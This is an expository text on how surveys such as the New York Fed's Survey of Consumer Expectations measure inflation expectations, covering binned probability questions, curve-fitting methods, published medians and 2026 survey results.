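News reports on forecasting surveys usually give a "consensus", the average or median of the panel's point forecasts, and compare it with the previous quarter's. The comparison can mislead because the panel's members change. Suppose three forecasters predict inflation of 2, 2 and 5 percent, for an average of 3. By the next quarter the first two have raised their forecasts to 2.5, the third has dropped out, and a newcomer also says 2.5. The consensus has fallen from 3 to 2.5, although everyone who answered both times now expects higher inflation.

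Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, showed that the SPF has this problem. They advised researchers to follow each forecaster separately or, if they must have an average, to take it over a fixed group. They calculated a median and an interquartile range from each forecaster's binned answers, then drew an arrow on a chart from the forecaster's position in one quarter to their position in the next. The arrow shows the change in the forecast along one axis and the change in how sure the forecaster is along the other.

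One of their charts covers the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. It shows the forecasters who gave probabilities for that year's GDP growth in both the third and fourth quarters. Nearly all of them lowered their medians, but some became less certain about growth and others more certain.

We would expect forecasters to be somewhat more certain by the fourth quarter, because most of 2001 was already over and they had less left to guess. The forecasters who became less certain are therefore more interesting, because they did so despite knowing more about the year. The point forecasts could have shown that the outlook had worsened, but not that some forecasters had become more certain and others less.

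A second chart covers Ben Bernanke's nomination in October 2005 to lead the Federal Reserve. Most forecasters raised their medians for inflation in 2006, though by very different amounts, and again some became more certain and others less. The chart can't show that the nomination caused these changes, because Hurricane Katrina had also struck between the two surveys and disrupted American oil production, which was reason enough to expect higher inflation.

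A changing panel is still a problem when a survey asks for probabilities. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, people leave, skip rounds and come back after long gaps. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) reports that the usual ways of combining their probability distributions can produce jumps that reflect who answered rather than economic news. Having distributions and keeping each person's answers separate both helped with the 2001 forecasts.

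### The case for a single number

Point forecasts remain popular partly because they are easy to collect. A respondent gives one number instead of as many as ten. Reading out ten ranges and keeping a running total would be slow on the telephone. A point forecast also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which outcomes to list.

Point forecasts also contain a good deal of information about the centre of people's beliefs. Manski reports that in the trials that led to the SCE, people's point forecasts were highly correlated with the means and medians calculated from their probabilities. This is compatible with the 58 percent in the later consistency check. If every respondent reported a number two points above her mean, the correlation with the means would be perfect, but many of the forecasts would still fail the check.

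Averaging forecasts helps further when someone only wants to know roughly what the public or a panel of experts expects. In a 1989 review of research on combining forecasts, Robert Clemen wrote that the results were "virtually unanimous" in showing that combined forecasts were more accurate. People often call this the wisdom of crowds.

Manski replies that much of this result is just algebra. For any set of point forecasts,

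average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the forecasts.

The squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, because the difference between them is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. Suppose two forecasters predict 2 and 6 percent and inflation turns out to be 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, while their average forecast of 4 has a squared error of 1. If inflation turns out to be 10 percent, the individual squared errors average 40 and the average forecast has a squared error of 36. That is still smaller, but the average forecast has missed by 6 points, and the forecaster who predicted 6 percent came closer. Medians have a similar advantage. If inflation comes in above the median forecast, everyone in the lower half of the panel has missed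 by at least as much as the median did.

How much a larger panel helps depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) examines how the performance of averaged SPF forecasts changes with the number of forecasters, partly by using a model in which the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation. If the errors also have the same variance, v, and average out to zero over time, the average of k forecasts has an error variance of

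v × (r + (1 − r)/k)

where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasters cuts the error variance to 60 percent of what it is for one. Twenty forecasters cut it to 52.5 percent, but no number of them can bring it below 50, because the rest comes from errors they share. The formula also leaves out any constant lean in one direction, such as a habit of reporting a rosier figure than one's own probabilities support. A lean like that passes straight into the average, however many forecasters are on the panel.

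## How the New York Fed built its binned question

The SPF had been asking economists to spread probabilities over ranges of inflation since 1968, and other surveys had been asking the public for probabilities since about 1990. The New York Fed's researchers still had to find out whether households could answer a binned question about inflation, and what to call inflation when asking them.

### From single chances to whole distributions

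The Bank of Italy was early to use the professionals' format with households. *Measuring Consumer Uncertainty about Future Inflation* (Bruine de Bruin, Manski and colleagues, 2009) notes that the Bank's Survey of Household Income and Wealth asked about future inflation and earnings growth in 1989 and 1991. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges. Economists later used the earnings answers to study how much people save because they are unsure of their future income.

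The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people, has asked percent-chance questions since 1992. Many of them concern events that either happen or don't, such as living to a certain age. One percentage is enough for such an event. If a worker sees a 30 percent chance of losing her job, she must see a 70 percent chance of keeping it. But income and inflation can take many values, so one percentage reveals only part of what a person believes about them.

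Dominitz and Manski dealt with this in the Survey of Economic Expectations, the telephone survey in which they also asked workers about losing their jobs. They started with a preliminary version in 1993 and continued until 2002. To learn what people expected to earn, they asked for the percent chance that income would be below a certain amount, then below a higher amount, and so on.

Interviewers first explained the scale, telling people that 2 or 5 percent might mean "almost no chance" and 45 or 55 percent a "pretty even chance". They then asked for the percent chance of rain the next day. The New York Fed later adapted this introduction for the SCE, replacing several of the round examples with numbers such as 18, 47 and 83, presumably to encourage people to use the whole scale.

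Threshold questions and bins collect the same kind of information. Carmen, from the earlier example, puts 20 percent on inflation between 0 and 2 percent, 45 on 2 to 4, 25 on 4 to 8 and 10 on 8 to 12. If an interviewer asked her about thresholds instead, she would add up her percentages from the bottom:

| Chance that inflation will be below | Carmen's answer | Increase from the line above |
|---|---|---|
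| 0 percent | 0 | |
| 2 percent | 20 | 20 |
| 4 percent | 65 | 45 |
| 8 percent | 90 | 25 |
| 12 percent | 100 | 10 |

The last column gives back her bins, because

chance of a value between a and b = chance of a value below b − chance of a value below a.

Nine thresholds therefore yield the same information as ten bins.

Thresholds allow people to give contradictory answers. If Carmen said 65 percent for "below 4" and then 60 percent for "below 8", she would be giving the range from 4 to 8 a chance of minus 5 percent. People can't easily make this mistake with bins, which is why Potter and colleagues preferred them. The main remaining check is whether the percentages add up to 100, which a computer can do while the person types. Thresholds have an advantage on the telephone because respondents need to think about only one number at a time. The New York Fed planned an online survey, so it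 could use bins without asking people to remember a list.

### "Inflation" or "prices in general"

In late 2006 the New York Fed, together with the Cleveland Fed and other partners, started the Household Inflation Expectations Project. Potter (2011), in *Improving Survey Measures of Inflation Expectations*, explained why economists knew so little about measuring households' expectations. Their models assumed rational expectations and seemed to work well for about 20 years, so economists had little need to ask households what they expected. Economists also get little training in writing survey questions. The New York Fed therefore brought in psychologists from Carnegie Mellon University who study how people make decisions and understand risk.

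The team was initially concerned about the wording of existing surveys. Most avoided the word "inflation" on the assumption that many people wouldn't understand it. Michigan's interviewers asked about "prices in general", and a Bank of England survey asked about "prices in shops generally".

The team tested Michigan's wording in the summer of 2007 with cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer to show how they understand a question. Some took "prices in general" to mean inflation, while others thought of the prices they had been paying, particularly for food and gasoline. Fewer people thought of particular purchases when asked about the "rate of inflation".

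The difference can be large. Suppose that gasoline makes up 4 percent of household spending and its price will rise by 30 percent, while all other prices rise by 2 percent. Inflation will then be

0.04 × 30 + 0.96 × 2 = 3.1 percent.

A driver who has the gas station in mind could easily answer 10 percent or more.

A few telephone interviews could not show how common each reading was, so the team added questions to the American Life Panel, whose members regularly answer online surveys for the research organisation RAND. About 700 members answered Michigan's question and then rated how much they had been thinking about "inflation", "the prices of things you spend money on" and other possible meanings. A significant fraction had thought about their own purchases, and people with less financial knowledge were more likely to do so. Respondents who thought about their own purchases tended to expect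 larger price increases. The researchers suspected this was because people notice price rises more than cuts, especially when the rises are large or affect things they buy often.

People who already expect high inflation might pay more attention to gas prices, so this pattern alone doesn't show that thinking about gasoline raises people's answers. Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and Topa therefore asked some participants to recall any price change, or the largest one, and others to recall the average change. Those who recalled particular changes remembered more extreme ones and then gave more extreme forecasts of inflation. In another study, the researchers didn't mention particular prices, but half of the participants thought of some anyway, and their forecasts were also more extreme.

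The team also compared "prices in general" and "rate of inflation" with a third wording, "prices you pay", which made people think of their own purchases even more. With "rate of inflation", people's forecasts were closer together and depended less on what they expected for food and gasoline. Respondents found "rate of inflation" somewhat harder, but the share who didn't answer rose by less than 1 percentage point.

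People might agree more closely because they are all repeating a figure from the news, so closer agreement doesn't prove that a question is better. A later experiment gives firmer evidence. Researchers told some participants how much food prices had risen and then asked for their expectations again. This information changed their forecasts for the "prices you pay" more than their forecasts for the rate of inflation, so the two wordings seem to measure different things.

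The New York Fed chose to ask about "inflation" rather than the prices people pay because it wanted to measure expectations about what central banks try to control. If the aim were only to predict what families do, their own prices might be the better subject. A family that expects its grocery bill to jump may cut back regardless of what it expects to happen to the overall price level.

Between May 2013 and September 2015, the bank also asked new SCE respondents to rate how well they understood what "inflation" means, from 1 for not knowing to 7 for knowing exactly. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 44 of 5,182 people chose 1, while 82 percent chose 5 or higher. These ratings show that people recognise the word and feel confident about it, but they don't measure whether people understand it.

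Respondents also rated how hard it was to express inflation as a number, from 1 for very easy to 7 for very difficult. Armantier and his co-authors take it as reassuring that 82 percent chose 5 or lower. But 5 is on the difficult side of the scale, so the figure includes some people who found the task fairly hard.

In the Netherlands, Bruine de Bruin and other researchers varied a survey's wording, whether people answered online or face to face, and whether they had an explicit chance to revise their answers. These features affected how many people answered, how much inflation they expected and how much their expectations differed. Differences between two countries' survey results may therefore come partly from how each survey is run.

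### Which future year to ask about

Central banks also want to know what people expect further ahead, once the effects of something like an oil shock have passed. Michigan's question covers "the next 5 to 10 years". When the New York Fed tested it, some people thought about the next five years and others about the next ten.

Some also gave the total rise over the whole period instead of the rise per year. Michigan's interviewers check for this only when the answer is above 5 percent, so they miss a person who says "5 percent" and means 5 percent over ten years, or about half a percent a year. When the New York Fed's researchers asked everyone in their test the follow-up question, the median forecast was 3.7 percent. If they had asked only those who answered above 5 percent, it would have been 4.3 percent.

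The New York Fed asked about a single year instead. In May 2016, for example, its medium-term question covered the twelve months from May 2018 to May 2019. People seemed to understand this better, and economists expect a change in interest rates to take about two to three years to have its full effect. In the experimental survey, the bank had asked for these medium-term expectations only as probabilities since spring 2008. The SCE now also collects point forecasts for later years and has added a longer-term question about the year starting four years ahead.

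### Could people fill in the bins?

The main tests of the bins ran in the American Life Panel from November 2007 to the summer of 2009. One group of 589 people answered a single survey, most of them around the start of 2008. A separate group took part in the bank's repeated experimental survey. Bruine de Bruin, Manski and their co-authors analysed 14 rounds of that survey, each with about 400 people.

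| | Single survey | Repeated survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who used more than one bin | 96 percent | 89 percent |
| Average number of bins used | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| People who left an empty bin between two they used | 1.3 percent | 1.6 percent |

In both groups, nearly everyone answered, and only about 1 percent gave percentages that did not add up to 100.

The software helped to produce these results. It encouraged people to answer any question they tried to skip and told them if their percentages didn't add up to 100. The participants were also unusually willing, since they had all completed a Michigan interview and then agreed to take further surveys online. For the repeated survey, the researchers counted only people who had taken part in at least five of the first nine rounds. The tests show that people who regularly answer surveys can fill in the bins with a little prompting, but they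 are weaker evidence about the general public.

The numbers on a completed form might also be meaningless. A person who sees eight boxes may put something in several of them only because she thinks she is supposed to. Some of the results are evidence against this explanation.

Fewer than 2 percent of people left a gap between the boxes they chose. Most would have left one if they had picked at random, because only five of the 70 ways to choose four boxes out of eight put all four next to one another.

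People also used fewer bins when they had more information. The researchers asked about respondents' own earnings, assuming they stayed in the same job, and offered the same eight bins. About 70 to 76 percent of people used more than one bin for earnings, and on average they used about three. If the layout of the form alone had made people spread out their answers, they would have spread them as widely for earnings as for prices.

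The researchers found more mixed evidence when they compared the bins with the point forecasts. The point-forecast question allowed people to name a range as well as a single number, and between 30 and 40 percent did so. Among them, people who named wider ranges tended to have wider distributions in the bins, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.58 in the two surveys. But whether a person named a range at all was almost uncorrelated with the spread of her distribution or the number of bins she used, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.11.

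People rated the binned question as slightly less clear and slightly harder than the point forecast. In a revised version of the paper, Bruine de Bruin, Manski and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the point forecast had always come first. Answering that easier question first may have made the bins seem harder, or it may have made them easier by getting people to think about inflation. The tests can't separate the two effects.

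The question in these tests was different from the SCE's, though the results are often quoted as evidence for the SCE's version. The test question was about "prices in general" and had only eight bins, with a single bin for all price falls of 4 percent or more. The results are good evidence that people can cope with this type of form, but the exact figures may not apply to the SCE.

### The final question

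The bank's researchers did more interviews and trial surveys between December 2012 and June 2013. The final question asks for the percent chance that, over the next 12 months, inflation or deflation will be in each of these ranges:

| Bin in the SCE | Width in percentage points | Bin in the earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 12 percent or higher | Open | Same |
| Inflation between 8 and 12 percent | 4 | Same |
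| Inflation between 4 and 8 percent | 4 | Same |
| Inflation between 2 and 4 percent | 2 | Same |
| Inflation between 0 and 2 percent | 2 | Same |
| Deflation between 0 and 2 percent | 2 | Same |
| Deflation between 2 and 4 percent | 2 | Same |
| Deflation between 4 and 8 percent | 4 | Part of "down by 4 percent or more" |
| Deflation between 8 and 12 percent | 4 | Part of "down by 4 percent or more" |
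| Deflation of 12 percent or higher | Open | Part of "down by 4 percent or more" |

The two extra bins make the scale symmetrical around zero, so half of its bins are for deflation. The bins are narrowest near zero, so respondents can be more precise about low inflation than about high inflation. The Federal Reserve's target of 2 percent is the border between two bins, so a person who expects inflation to be close to the target has to divide her probability between them or put it all in one.

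The researchers who built the question chose the ranges in the earlier tests based on past price changes and how people responded in interviews and pilots. They didn't think they had found the ideal set of bins. In 2017 Potter and colleagues wrote that much research was still needed on how many bins to use, how wide to make them, where to put them and whether to adjust them for each person.

A running total at the bottom of the list changes as the respondent types. If she tries to finish with a total of 90, a message asks her to make her numbers add up to 100. The SCE uses the same ranges for national home prices and also asks people for probabilities about their own earnings.

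The SCE's point-forecast question first asks the respondent whether she expects inflation or deflation, and a note explains that deflation is the opposite of inflation. She then gives her best guess of the rate. Manski reported in 2017 that the survey randomly gave some respondents the point-forecast question first and others the binned question first. This avoids the weakness of the earlier tests, because researchers can compare the two groups to see whether the order matters.

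Unlike Michigan's respondents, people answering the SCE's point-forecast questions can't choose "stay the same". When the researchers tested that option, many people chose it, but a substantial share of them had in mind a change of more than half a percent. Respondents who expect no change can choose either direction and enter zero. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know which version came closer to people's true beliefs, but they preferred the version without the option because it collected more information.

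### Who answers it

The SCE's respondents are household heads, meaning people who own, are buying or rent their home, so an adult who lives with her parents would not usually count. The New York Fed's monthly sample is about 1,200, down from about 1,300 in 2017.

The New York Fed found its respondents through the Conference Board, a business research group that sends a consumer confidence questionnaire to a random sample of American addresses every month. At the end of the questionnaire, the group asked people with internet access and email whether they would like to join a paid online survey. The New York Fed invited about 300 of the volunteers each month.

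Many people who answer the mail survey never join the SCE. From October 2013 to September 2015, about 41 percent of those who answered it had internet access and volunteered. In 2014, 46 percent of the people invited never completed a first SCE survey. At these rates, about 22 of every 100 people who answered the mail survey would have joined if the bank had invited every volunteer.

The bank corrects for some of this by inviting more people from groups that are less likely to take part. People 60 or older made up 46 percent of those who answered the mail survey but 30 percent of SCE respondents, while the share under 30 rose from 4 percent to 12 percent. Armantier and colleagues found that volunteers' views of the economy were close to those of everyone who answered the mail survey, although volunteers were slightly more optimistic and expected slightly lower inflation. This comparison can't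 include people who ignored the mail survey.

Respondents earn $15 for each monthly survey. The bank chose this amount after randomly offering people $10, $15 or $20. In the first month, 61 percent of the $10 group responded, 66 percent of the $15 group and only 56 percent of the $20 group. The bank used an older list of names for the $20 group, which may explain the low rate, so the result isn't good evidence that higher pay discourages people from responding.

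New people join every month as others finish their twelve months. Those who complete a second survey usually complete all twelve. Of the people who joined in 2014, 26 percent didn't complete a second survey and 58 percent completed all twelve, so researchers can follow many of the same people for a full year.

Invitations go out in three batches, usually on the 2nd, 11th and 20th of the month, so that the answers cover the whole month. If the price of oil jumps on the 15th, some people will answer before the news and others after it. The monthly figure combines both groups, but researchers can use the response dates to compare them.

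The New York Fed first published results in January 2014, seven months after the survey began.

### Other central banks

The Bank of Canada was the first to follow the New York Fed's design closely. It has run a largely comparable survey since 2015, but quarterly instead of monthly. Germany's Bundesbank and the European Central Bank later included binned inflation questions in their own household surveys.

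Some institutions have also asked businesses for probabilities. The Bank of Italy did so in a 1993 survey of manufacturers, which economists used to study whether firms invest less when they are unsure about demand for their products. By 2017 the Atlanta Fed and the US Census Bureau were asking senior managers for probabilities about their firms' future sales, employment and investment. Most business surveys still asked for answers in words or for a single number.

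## From bin percentages to published statistics

Each SCE respondent fills in up to ten boxes, but the New York Fed publishes a single monthly figure for expected inflation over the next year. To get that figure, the bank fits a curve to each person's percentages, calculates the mean of each curve, and takes the median of those means. It needs a curve, or some other assumption, because the percentages don't show how a person's probability is spread within each bin.

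### Three bins or more

For people who use at least three bins, the bank fits a generalised beta distribution, the curve that Engelberg, Manski and Williams had used for professional forecasters. It runs from a lower limit l to an upper limit r, and two positive numbers, a and b, control its shape. For any x between l and r, the chance of a value below x is

F(x) = (1 / B(a, b)) × ∫ uᵃ⁻¹ (1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to (x − l)/(r − l).

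B(a, b) is the same integral with u running from 0 to 1, and dividing by it makes the total probability 100 percent. If a and b are both above 1, the curve has a single peak, which is closer to the low end when a is smaller than b. The curve gets narrower as both numbers grow. The mean is l + (r − l) × a/(a + b).

The limits l and r are normally the outer edges of the lowest and highest bins the person used. Carmen used the four bins between 0 and 12 percent, so her curve runs from 0 to 12. Her answers put 20 percent of her probability below 2, 65 percent below 4 and 90 percent below 8. A computer then looks for the a and b that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the curve and these totals:

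[F(2) − 0.20]² + [F(4) − 0.65]² + [F(8) − 0.90]².

If someone uses three neighbouring bins, the two limits between them are just enough to determine a and b. Carmen has three such limits, so her curve can only fit them approximately.

The best fit for Carmen has an a of about 2.4 and a b of about 5.7. Its mean is 12 × 2.4/8.1, or about 3.6 percent, and its interquartile range is about 2.6 points. The curve puts 22 percent of its probability below 2 percent inflation and 63 percent below 4 percent, close to what she said. But it gives inflation above 8 percent a chance of about one in seventy, where she said one in ten, because a curve steep enough to match her answers around 3 percent falls too quickly to match her answer for high inflation.

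### Two bins, or one

Two neighbouring bins share only one limit, and many beta curves would match it. The bank therefore uses an isosceles triangle, which needs only one number once one end of its base is fixed.

Suppose Daniel puts 80 percent on inflation between 2 and 4 percent and 20 percent on 4 to 8. The bank's rules start his triangle at 2 and let its upper end, r, vary until 20 percent of the area lies above 4:

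2 × (r − 4)² / (r − 2)² = 0.20.

This gives an r of about 4.92. The triangle is symmetrical, so its mean is halfway along the base, at about 3.46 percent. The interquartile range of an isosceles triangle is about 29.3 percent of its base, which for Daniel is 0.86 percentage points. The curve assigns zero probability to inflation above 4.92 percent, although Daniel may have been thinking of 7 percent when he filled in the second box.

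Armantier and colleagues give the rules for determining the triangle. When the two closed bins have the same width, the triangle's base covers all of the bin with more than half the probability and part of the other. If each bin has exactly half, the base covers both. When the widths differ, as Daniel's do, the base covers all of the narrower bin if that bin has more than 40 percent of the probability, and all of the wider bin otherwise.

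For some answers, the 40 percent rule extends the triangle into a bin the respondent left empty. If Daniel had put 30 percent on 2 to 4 and 70 percent on 4 to 8, the rule would end his triangle at 8, and the triangle would have to start at about 1.5 percent to have 30 percent of its area below 4. A triangle from 2 to about 7.2 would match his answers and stay inside his bins. The same problem arises whenever the narrower bin has between about 22 and 40 percent of the probability.

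If one of the two bins is open, the triangle starts at the edge of the closed bin farther from the open one, and the percentages determine how far it stretches. A respondent who puts 70 percent on 8 to 12 and 30 percent on "12 percent or higher" gets a triangle from 8 to about 14.5.

The bank does not fit a curve for people who use two bins with a gap between them, or whose percentages do not add up to 100. Together these groups make up less than 2 percent of the sample.

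When someone uses only one bin, the bank spreads the probability evenly across it. Becker and colleagues note that the original method used a triangle here too. Tom is certain that inflation will be between 2 and 4 percent, so his interquartile range is 1 percentage point with an even spread and 0.59 with a triangle.

The switch from an even spread to a triangle also has an odd effect. Under the bank's rules, Tom counts as more uncertain than Daniel, with an interquartile range of 1 against 0.86, although Tom rules out everything above 4 percent and Daniel does not. If Tom moved one percentage point of probability into the next bin up, his measured uncertainty would fall to 0.63.

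### Simpler methods

A researcher could avoid curve-fitting by putting each bin's probability at its midpoint, or by spreading it evenly across the bin. Carmen's results under the three methods are:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Chance of inflation above 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the midpoints | 4.05 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 10 percent |
| Even spread within bins | 4.05 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 10 percent |
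| Fitted beta curve | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | About 1 percent |

The midpoint method is easy to check by hand, but it finds quartiles poorly because it can only place them at bin midpoints. It puts Carmen's quartiles at 3 and 6. Spreading the probability evenly within each bin gives 2.2 and 5.6, but assumes that her probability drops suddenly at each bin limit. The beta curve avoids these sudden drops but does not reproduce her percentages.

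The gap is unusually large for Carmen because her answers are hard to fit with a beta curve. Among the 101 Americans who answered the SCE's version of the question in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the average mean was 5.56 percent with fitted curves and 5.87 percent with midpoints. The average standard deviation was 3.08 points with curves and 3.81 with midpoints, so people looked about a fifth less uncertain with curves. Among 1,356 German respondents who saw the same bins in June 2022, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.12 and 2.18, so no fixed correction would convert one method's results into the other's.

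### The bins with no outer limit

Midpoints and even spreads don't work for "12 percent or higher" until a researcher decides where the bin ends. Suppose Carmen moves her top 10 percent into that bin. Her mean and standard deviation under the midpoint method then depend on the assumed limit:

| Assumed upper limit | Midpoint of the open bin | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | 14 | 4.45 | 3.6 |
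| 20 percent | 16 | 4.65 | 4.2 |
| 38 percent | 25 | 5.55 | 6.7 |

A limit of 16 makes the open bin as wide as its neighbour. Becker and colleagues made it twice as wide, which gives 20. The limit of 38 percent is the highest the New York Fed allows, for either inflation or deflation. When a person uses three or more bins, including an open one, the bank estimates the end of the curve within that limit, along with a and b.

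Assuming an even spread, Carmen's interquartile range is 3.4 points in all three rows, because the top 10 percent of her probability lies outside the middle half. This is partly why the bank uses the interquartile range to measure uncertainty. Armantier and colleagues add that the published statistics are generally not sensitive to the limit of 38.

That protection weakens once a person puts more than a quarter of her probability in an open bin. If Carmen put 30 percent there, her upper quartile would be 12.7 with a limit of 16 and 16.3 with a limit of 38. Many respondents can put that much in an open bin when inflation is high.

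### From people to headlines

Once every respondent has a curve, the bank combines the results across people. Its main published measures are:

| Published measure | What the bank takes from each person | How it combines people |
|---|---|---|
| Median expected inflation | Mean of the fitted curve | Median |
| Median inflation uncertainty | Interquartile range of the fitted curve | Median |
| Disagreement | Mean of the fitted curve, or the point forecast | 75th percentile minus 25th percentile |
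| Median point prediction | Point forecast | Interpolated median |
| Chance of losing one's job, and similar questions | One percentage | Mean |

If the whole sample were Carmen, Daniel and Tom, median expected inflation would be Daniel's 3.5 percent and median uncertainty would be Tom's 1 percentage point. The two medians can come from different people, so they don't describe the beliefs of any one typical household.

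The bank emphasises the median of the implied means over the median point forecast because people's point forecasts don't all represent the same statistic. Its interactive charts show both medians.

People usually give point forecasts in whole numbers, and an ordinary median of whole numbers tends to stay put for months and then jump by a full point. The bank smooths this out by interpolating. For each answer x, it calculates

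C(x) = share of people answering x or less − half the share answering exactly x.

It then finds the neighbouring answers L and H whose values of C lie on either side of 0.5, and calculates

median = L + (H − L) × [0.5 − C(L)] / [C(H) − C(L)].

Suppose 20 percent of people say 2, 35 percent say 3, 15 percent say 4 and 30 percent say 5. The ordinary median is 3. Let C(x) be the share of people who answer below x plus half the share who answer x. C(3) is 0.375 and C(4) is 0.625, so the interpolated median is 3.5. If 6 percent of people switch from 3 to 4, the ordinary median jumps to 4, while the interpolated median rises only to 3.62. Interpolation matters less for the implied means, which take many more values. The bank does not use it for median uncertainty.

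These medians are also weighted by income, education, age and region. Between October 2013 and September 2015, people with no more than a high-school education made up 12 percent of respondents but about 37 percent of American household heads. College graduates made up 54 percent of respondents but 32 percent of household heads. An answer from the less educated group therefore counted, on average, about five times as much as a graduate's.

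Individual answers vary much more than the headline median. Armantier and colleagues found that among people who joined in 2014, the median respondent's implied mean changed by almost 1.4 percentage points between the first survey and the second. Some of this change is probably due to people getting used to the questions. But the mix of new and experienced respondents stays about the same from month to month, so the bank argues that changes in the median should reflect real changes in beliefs.

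### Reading a monthly release

The New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) begins its summary of the August 2026 results with median expected inflation, which was 3.6 percent at the one-year horizon, 3.2 percent at three years and 3.0 percent at five years. Only the three-year figure had changed, falling 0.1 points. Each of the SCE's longer horizons covers a single year, so the 3.2 percent was for August 2028 to August 2029.

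The release next reports that disagreement fell at the one-year horizon and rose at the three- and five-year horizons. Median uncertainty rose at one and five years and fell at three. So for inflation over the next year, the expectations of the middle half of respondents moved closer together, while the typical respondent became less sure. The release gives only the direction of these changes, not their size.

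The release also reports that people expected home prices to rise by 3.0 percent. For particular goods and services, the expected increases were 4.6 percent for gasoline, 5.3 for food, 9.1 for medical care, 6.1 for college and 6.6 for rent. All five are well above the 3.6 percent expected for overall inflation. Households may really expect these prices to rise faster than prices overall, but the five figures come from point forecasts and the 3.6 percent comes from bins, so part of the gap could be due to the question format.

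Expected gasoline inflation had risen by 1.7 points in a month, but expected overall inflation hadn't moved. That is consistent with *Consumer Vibe Check* (Kim and Sung, 2026), which followed individual SCE respondents from 2013 to 2025 and found only a moderate link between the two. When people raised their gasoline forecasts, they tended to expect higher overall inflation and become less certain about it, but their inflation expectations changed little when they lowered their gasoline forecasts.

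In the labour-market section, the 44.4 percent for "mean unemployment expectations" is the average chance people gave that the unemployment rate would be higher in a year's time, not a forecast of the rate itself. The 13.8 percent for job loss is also an average probability, so it doesn't mean that 13.8 percent of workers expected to lose their jobs. Expected earnings growth, at 2.9 percent, is a median.

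A single release is easier to judge alongside the year's other releases. Before the war with Iran began to affect prices, the New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Soften Slightly, but Delinquency Expectations Improve* (2026) reported a median of 3.0 percent at every horizon. The later figures come from the New York Fed (2026) for March, the New York Fed (2026) for June, EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) for September and October, and Reuters' *NY Fed finds moderating expected inflation and anxiety over finances* (2026) for November.

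| 2026 survey | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| March | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| June | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| August | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| September | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| October | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| November | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Most of the movement was at the one-year horizon. The five-year median was 3.0 percent in all seven surveys, which would reassure a central banker, although it is still above the Fed's 2 percent target. Reuters cited falling gasoline prices as a likely reason for November's drop. People were more worried about work, however. Revell (2026) reports in *Consumers expect inflation to ease, but another concern is growing* that respondents in November put their chance of losing their job at 15.4 percent on average.

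This year's rise is small compared with the one during the previous inflation surge. *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one-year median stayed near 2.8 percent from 2014 to 2021, then rose by more than 4 percentage points by June 2022.

### What the curve adds

A respondent assigns a probability to each bin. The curve fitted to these answers also determines how that probability is spread within the bins, and some of that spread has no basis in the answers.

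Fitting a curve to the bin percentages can add a single peak that the respondent's answers don't have. Suppose she thinks a war will either end soon, leaving inflation near 1 percent, or drag on and push it to 10. She puts a 45 percent chance on inflation between 0 and 2 percent, 5 percent on 2 to 4, 5 percent on 4 to 8, and 45 percent on 8 to 12. A single-peaked curve would put the peak in the middle, where she sees little chance of inflation falling.

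The beta formula allows a U shape when a and b are both below 1, although Armantier and colleagues describe the curve as having one peak. Becker and colleagues report that the SCE permits U-shaped fits. A U shape suits this respondent better than a single peak, but it places her two peaks at exactly 0 and 12 percent, the ends of her range, instead of near 1 and 10. If she had left the two middle bins empty, the bank would not have fitted a curve for her, so this rule leaves out the people whose beliefs are most clearly divided.

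The curve can also remove a lopsided risk. One way to measure lopsidedness compares the two quartiles, Q1 and Q3, with the median:

(Q1 + Q3 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1).

The result is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive when the upper side extends further. Carmen scores 0.34 with an even spread within bins and less than 0.1 with the beta curve. Daniel scores zero whatever he believes, because an isosceles triangle is always symmetrical.

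A researcher could allow for asymmetry by putting the peak of the curve at the person's point forecast. If Daniel's forecast is 3 percent, a lopsided triangle that starts at 2, peaks at 3 and has 20 percent of its area above 4 ends at about 5.2. His interquartile range rises from 0.86 to 0.97. This method uses more of his survey answers, but it assumes that his point forecast is his mode, when he may have meant his mean or median. It also fails if his forecast lies outside the bins he used.

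Researchers can test such alternatives because the bank releases the individual answers, along with each person's implied mean, nine months after each survey.

For tail risks, it is often better not to fit a curve. Carmen typed 10 percent for inflation above 8 percent, and a researcher can average such answers across people directly. This only works for cut-offs that are also bin limits. Her chance of inflation above 5 percent depends on the method, and is about 29 percent with an even spread and 21 percent with the beta curve.

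## How respondents use the percent scale

Every method of turning binned answers into statistics starts from the percentages people type. When Carmen typed 10 percent for inflation above 8 percent, she may have meant a probability of 8 percent, or anything from 5 to 20 percent, or only that high inflation seemed unlikely.

### Who rounds, and where

Some people do refuse percent-chance questions or answer only 0, 50 and 100, as sceptics warned Manski, but there are few of them. The 2006 Health and Retirement Study asked 38 of these questions, about people's health, their finances and the wider economy. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, sorted its 17,191 respondents by the least rounded answer each of them gave:

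| Least rounded answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No answer to any question | 2.5 percent |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9 percent |
| Only 0, 50 or 100 | 2.3 percent |
| Another multiple of 10, such as 30 | 26.3 percent |
| Another multiple of 5, such as 35 | 51.3 percent |
| A number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7 percent |
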